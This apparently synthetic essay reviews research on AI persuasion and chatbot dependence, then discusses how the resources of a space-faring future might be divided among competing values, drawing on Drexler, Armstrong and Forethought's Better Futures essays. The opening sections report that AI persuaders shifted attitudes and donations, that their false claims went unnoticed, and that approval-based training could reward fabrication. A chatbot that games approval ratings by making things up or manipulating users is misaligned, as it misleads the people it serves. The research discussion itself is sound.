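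Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and just as strongly linked to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. So if a developer trained a chatbot on how much people felt they had learned, the ratings would do little to discourage it from making things up.

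The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting them give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

There is therefore good evidence that a conversation with an AI can change what people say they believe and what they do straight afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one trial in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and another in which it talked people into them. However, these systems were instructed to persuade, so the trials don't show that training a chatbot on approval would lead it to try to persuade people.

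Most of the effect wore off. The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it is still one of the best measurements of how long AI persuasion lasts.

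### Whether people came to want different things

One could say that these trials changed people's preferences, since an attitude to a policy is itself a preference. But new information can change an attitude without changing what someone cares about, as with the viewer who discovered a good history channel. For example, a man who wants cheaper housing might support a rent cap only because an AI told him it would lower rents.

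Researchers could check for this by giving everyone the same accurate information at the end and seeing whether the groups still differed. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't do this. Even if they had, they would have had very little to explain, because only 1.9 points remained after several months.

The study of Claude conversations is more relevant to the question because it measured dependence on the chatbot and attachment to it. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Some of these people may have come to prefer a chatbot's company through using one. Others may have turned to it because they were already lonely. We can't tell these groups apart from the study's data, which covers single conversations and doesn't follow anyone over time.

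The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose during 2025. People may have come to want more guidance from chatbots, they may have become more comfortable talking about personal problems, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

None of this shows that chatbots leave people's deeper preferences unchanged. A conversation in the persuasion trials typically lasted 14 minutes, while some people talk to a chatbot every day. Estimating the effect of repeated conversations from a single one requires knowing how their effects combine. Suppose the AI's effect fades by the same proportion each month, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months. If people had the same conversation every month and the effects simply added up, the total shift would level off at about 74 points, which is hardly plausible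 on a 100-point scale. If each conversation only restored the original effect, the shift would never exceed 12.9 points. The truth presumably lies somewhere in between. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics for future research.

### What longer studies would have to measure

To show a lasting change in preferences, researchers would have to know what people wanted before they started using a chatbot. They could assign people at random to chatbots trained in different ways, perhaps one on immediate ratings and another on ratings given a month later, and ask them regularly what they want for at least a year or two. Since most of the persuasion effect faded within ten months, researchers running a shorter trial could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

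At the end, everyone would stop using their chatbot for a few months and then choose among the same options with the same information. If Priya's group still avoided honest criticism, and knew as much as everyone else about its benefits, that would be evidence of a new preference and not just a habit or a false belief.

Researchers should also ask people to rate the same conversation twice, once at the time and again after they have lived with the results. This would show how often approval turns into regret, which the Claude study couldn't show. For people who are still satisfied because they still believe something false, researchers would need other evidence, such as what happened to their savings and what their friends and families think.

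Such a trial would have to be large. If only 2% of people are as easily exploited as the gameable users in the simulations, a trial with 10,000 participants would include about 200 of them, divided among several chatbots. An average over all participants could hide serious harm to this group. People would also drop out. About 69% of the participants in the first three persuasion experiments answered the later survey. If a trial kept 69% of its remaining participants every ten months, only about a tenth would be left after five years. If the people whose lives had gone worst were the most likely to leave, the results would look too good.

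Privacy is another obstacle, because following a person for years means linking her conversations, many of them about her health or her marriage. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to look at trends. Volunteers could agree to longer storage, but they might confide less if they knew researchers would read what they wrote.

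Chatbots also change too quickly for such a trial. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, so a five-year trial would have to either keep an outdated model running or let the model change. Letting it change is more realistic, but the trial would then measure the effect of a company's training methods over several years rather than the effect of any one chatbot.

Even a very good trial on adults would leave out the people who matter most to a long-run test, children who grow up with chatbots. Researchers can compare what an adult wanted before she used a chatbot with what she wants later, but they can't do this for a child who has talked to one since she learned to speak. They could instead compare her with children who grew up without chatbots, but if nearly every family uses them, there may be few such children, and their upbringing will probably differ in other ways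 too.

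## Dividing the resources of space among competing values

Recommender systems and chatbots can raise a preference score by changing what people want. Advanced AI could also raise it by supplying far more of what people already want. If machines could do nearly all work, including building more machines, people might eventually use the matter and energy of other stars. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) put the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect at 20 billion. That might seem enough to give everyone what they want.

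### Wants that can and cannot be filled

A preference is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it completely. Someone who wants a house by a lake, a good doctor and evenings with friends would gain nothing from a second planet. A preference is unsatiable if more resources would always satisfy it further. Examples are a collector's wish to own as many galaxies as possible and an altruist's wish for as many happy people as possible to exist.

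Unsatiable preferences differ in how quickly the gains from extra resources shrink, if they shrink at all. The altruist may value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, so the value of her share is linear in resources. Someone else may value each doubling of his share equally, so one more galaxy adds very little once he has a billion.

Abundance can settle a conflict over scarce things when people don't need to have the same one. Two families who both want a lake can each have one. Abundance helps much less when they want the same holy city, or when each wants to be richer than the other. It also can't settle a conflict about what happens everywhere. Some environmentalists might want most of the reachable universe kept as a nature reserve, while other people would think it a waste to leave so many lifeless planets unused. An environmentalist who objects to what people do with the rest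 of the galaxies wouldn't be satisfied with any share of them.

### Why grabbing everything may not pay

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the hopeful case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He considers two parties dividing a stock of resources that is about to grow, and assumes that each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. The table shows how many doublings each party gains or loses if they start with equal shares.

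| Growth in total resources | Each party, if they split equally | A party that takes 90% | The party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 times | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 |

If resources grow by 50%, one party's greed leaves the other much worse off than before, but if they grow a thousandfold, even the loser ends up with 200 times what it had. Drexler calls the region where every party gains a great deal "Paretotopia", after the Pareto principle.

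Greed also risks a fight. Suppose a party that tries to grab more and fails keeps what it started with. With 50% growth, trying to take 90% is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 59%. With thousandfold growth, an equal split is better once the chance of failure reaches about 8%. A real war could be worse than this assumes, leaving both sides with much less than they started with.

The argument depends on how people look at the decision. Taking 90% instead of half is worth 0.85 of a doubling in both rows, so the temptation is the same size in both. In the second row, it only looks small beside the gain that both parties can share. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges that it matters whether people face the whole expansion as a single decision. If the growth came as seventeen successive increases of 50%, which also multiply resources by about a thousand,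 each would bring back the temptation in the first row.

What the parties want also matters. If a party's preferences are linear in resources, getting 90% of them is worth 80% more to it than getting half, and it would accept a 44% chance of failure to try for the larger share. The collector and the altruist therefore have much more reason to fight than the families at the lake. The later article adds that a wish for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone is. Wealth rankings are easier to accommodate. In Drexler's picture, the billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft.

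### Mixing values

Drexler divides resources between owners. Stuart Armstrong, who distrusts even his own extrapolated volition, has made a similar case for dividing them between values. Let U_P measure how well a future satisfies our preferences and U_H how much pleasure we get. An AI could maximise a mixture of the two,

U = q × U_P + (1 − q) × U_H

where q is the weight on preferences. Armstrong thinks that any q from 5% to 95% would give an acceptable future, although the futures at the two ends would be very different. Near 0 we would be happy, but our wishes would count for nothing. Near 1 we might get everything we wanted and be miserable. Few people, he thinks, would risk the survival of the universe to move q around between those extremes.

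A reader objected that if U_P is the correct standard, a low q that halves it is as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. Armstrong answered that people care about both things and that no particular q is the true one. He saw no reason to follow a formal theory that rejected what people want, even if it was somehow "correct". He admitted that his account was still handwavy.

A weighted sum doesn't always produce a mixture, though. If both values grow in proportion to the resources spent on them, the AI should spend everything on the one with more weight, so at q = 51% pleasure gets nothing. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, preferences get a share of q and pleasure gets the rest. Armstrong's range of acceptable futures therefore needs diminishing returns or a different formula. He mentions a "smooth minimum", which depends mostly on whichever value is doing worst.

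### Why a wonderful future might fall far short

*Better Futures* is a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. In them, the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote some of them with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a future could please nearly everyone and still miss most of the value it could have had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, much as Harsanyi measured utility. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, is worth 1. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, without war or pollution. If this were worth only 0.1, we should give it up for an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction.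 They admit that such a trade seems bizarre, but conclude that most plausible moral views support something like it.

One of their reasons is that a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. They suggest thinking of value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only 0.07. If each of five factors is random between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and fewer than 2% of futures are at least half as good as one in the top thousandth.

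These numbers depend on how someone divides the factors. Splitting each of the five factors in two would lower the expected product from 3% to 0.1%, although the futures would be the same. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, objects that a product of factors between 0 and 1 can't represent a future that is worse than nothing. A civilisation that spread suffering animals across the galaxy, or mistreated vast numbers of digital minds, could be much worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't deny this, but they chose to focus on making good futures better.

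Their other main reason concerns scale. If value is linear in resources, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the value that was possible. How the resources are used also matters, because some uses may be far better than others. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If minds built differently from ours could have much better experiences than any human, a universe full of ordinary happiness would miss out on most of the value it could have had.

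One can avoid this by capping value at a level that a common-sense utopia nearly reaches. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such views have their own problems. If the cap applies to good and bad things separately, a star system's worth of misery can cancel most of the value of a civilisation that fills the reachable universe. If it applies to the balance of good over bad, a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness have zero total value, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole mostly great. These problems are real, but they aren't obviously harder to accept than the gamble with extinction.

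### Ten groups and one universe

The preference test can put a limit on value too, because a group whose wants are all met can't score any higher. Suppose ten groups divide everything within reach. Nine have satiable preferences, and each needs only 1% of the resources to be fully satisfied. The tenth wants to build as many cathedrals as possible, and its satisfaction grows in proportion to its share. It gets the other 91%, so the average satisfaction is (9 × 100% + 91%) / 10, or 99.1%.

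| Standard used to judge this future | Score |
|---|---|
| Average satisfaction of the ten groups | 99.1% |
| The values of any of the nine satiable groups | 100% |
| The values of the tenth group | 91% |
| Another value that grows with resources, which all ten groups' projects serve a thousandth as well as the best use would | 0.1% |

If the tenth group is right about what matters, the future achieves 91% of what it could, but it may achieve almost nothing if none of the ten groups cares about what matters.

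The difference barely affects average satisfaction, which depends very little on what happens to most of the universe. If the tenth group got only 10% and the remaining 81% went to waste, the average would still be 91%. That seems sensible if resources matter only because people want them, but careless if the wasted galaxies could have held billions of good lives.

### Value that nobody would endorse

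A defender of the preference test can reply that nothing fits the description in the last row of the table. If nobody would want the missing thing, even after learning all the facts and thinking for as long as they liked, it is hard to see what could make it valuable. Armstrong gave his reader a similar answer.

MacAskill (2025) says that the essays in *Better Futures* don't depend on moral realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks. Someone who isn't a realist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. On that reading, the ten groups may be missing something they would want if they thought about it longer. The reply then no longer applies, because somebody would endorse the missing value.

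The case is harder if the groups reflect and still don't care. Suppose digital minds build the cathedrals, and their designers have made them enjoy serving and never complain. The ten groups approve on reflection, and so do the minds. Many people today would still think something had gone wrong. Counting their objection would make the future's score depend on people who aren't in it, but ignoring it would let a designer get a perfect score for any future by making its inhabitants endorse it.

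The reply is convincing against a value that no possible thinker would care about, but it is much weaker when "nobody" means only the people who happen to live in that future.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

The problem would be smaller if people came to agree about what is valuable and acted on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this is doubtful.

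People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences both want a cure for malaria. With enough technology, the first might want a universe of undifferentiated bliss, which the second might consider nearly worthless. People may also agree now only because they have reflected so little, and their views could move very far apart as they reflect more.

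Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people might not want advice that challenges their basic values, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had satisfied their own wants, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

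Forethought's main argument is a dilemma. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who discovered it wouldn't want to act on it. If there isn't, nothing draws different people to the same conclusions. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently, and shared human preferences are far too vague to settle such questions.

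The review of the series criticizes the essay for assuming that reflection is how people would find the moral truth, if there is one. This criticism is fair because moral knowledge might depend on feelings or experiences that an AI adviser lacks. But it is also another reason to doubt that people will converge, so it hardly weakens the essay's conclusion.

### Trade between moral views

People who disagree can still make deals. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to utilitarians. Both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could bargain for those minds to be treated well, like the vegans in CEV's parliament.

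Deals are harder between groups that both want as much as possible. Suppose eight satiable groups are fully satisfied with 1% of the resources each, and two insatiable groups split the other 92% equally. One wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, so each is 46% satisfied. Average satisfaction is still 89.2%, but neither insatiable group thinks the future is mostly great.

The two groups might do better by creating minds that are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If each such mind supplied 70% as much bliss and 70% as much wisdom as a specialised one, both groups would be 64% satisfied. If it supplied less than 50% of each, they would do better to keep their shares separate. Forethought suspects that hybrids will usually fall below 50% for linear views, because the best way to serve each view is likely to be very specific. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile,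 as when two groups both value worship but have different gods.

The review of the series also objects that trade matters only under a very specific set of conditions, in which some people, but not everyone, hold the correct moral view and have enough power to bargain. This objection is weaker when applied to the preference test, because trade can satisfy more preferences whether or not any of the traders holds the correct moral view.

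A later essay, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), describes another way people can gain by cooperating. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people has one unit of money. Each values a unit at 1 if she spends it on herself, and at 0.01 if it goes to ending factory farming, whoever spends it. Acting alone, each spends her unit on herself. If they all agree to spend their units on ending factory farming, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 instead of 1. Nobody's values have to change, but people need a way to ensure that others pay their share.

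### How threats could spoil it

Bargaining also allows threats like those in Cederborg's examples. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may wish that Alice had never been part of the bargaining.

The damage this does depends partly on how heavily bad things count against good ones. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and 99% on good things.

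| Weight of a bad thing against a good one | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | −1% |

MacAskill tentatively gives bad things like suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things like happiness. At a weight of 10, threats would have to take up about 9% of resources to cancel out all the good. But some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any benefit of the same size, in which case a smaller share would be enough. Those with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

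The preference test can badly understate such harm. Suppose one of the nine satiable groups cares only about animals. If Alice's group carries out its threat, the animal group's satisfaction falls from 100% to 0% and the average falls from 99.1% to 89.1%. As with the tormented digital minds, the number of victims does not affect the score unless their own preferences count.

Preventing threats wouldn't be enough to protect trade. If a few people hold all the power, the best values may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of Forethought's argument, compares this to most rich countries' bans on drugs that a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy.

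### Aiming for the best or improving what we have

MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of the best feasible future. The possibility of convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. He uses figures like these to argue for working on the quality of the future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the future is then worth 10%, guaranteeing survival adds 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. The comparison shows how much there is to gain but not how much anyone could achieve by trying, and MacAskill considers this gap the weakest part of his case.

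*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a week of discussion of the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse conceded that measuring futures as fractions of the best one can make a good future sound barren. He said that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the maximum could still be far better than the world today, and the happiness in it would be just as real. He also said that someone could reasonably think a great future was within reach if she cared mainly about her own part of the universe and expected the rest to avoid anything repugnant. According to the essays, this view is harder to defend than it looks, but he didn't think it was hopeless.

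Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching the best future to sailing to a small, distant island. One reader in the thread pointed out that, by their own account, the ship will probably miss the island. He would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps moving towards better futures even if it never reaches the best one.

MacAskill's advice is closer to this than the island suggests. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could find its way to a near-best future, rather than committing now to a particular ideal. In January 2026 Forethought published a provisional list of viatopia's features, which include very low risks of catastrophe, the ability to gain from trade, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The reader would be content with a very good state that was easy to reach and hard to disturb. MacAskill thinks such a state could be a serious loss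 if it was so hard to disturb that nobody could ever leave it for something better.
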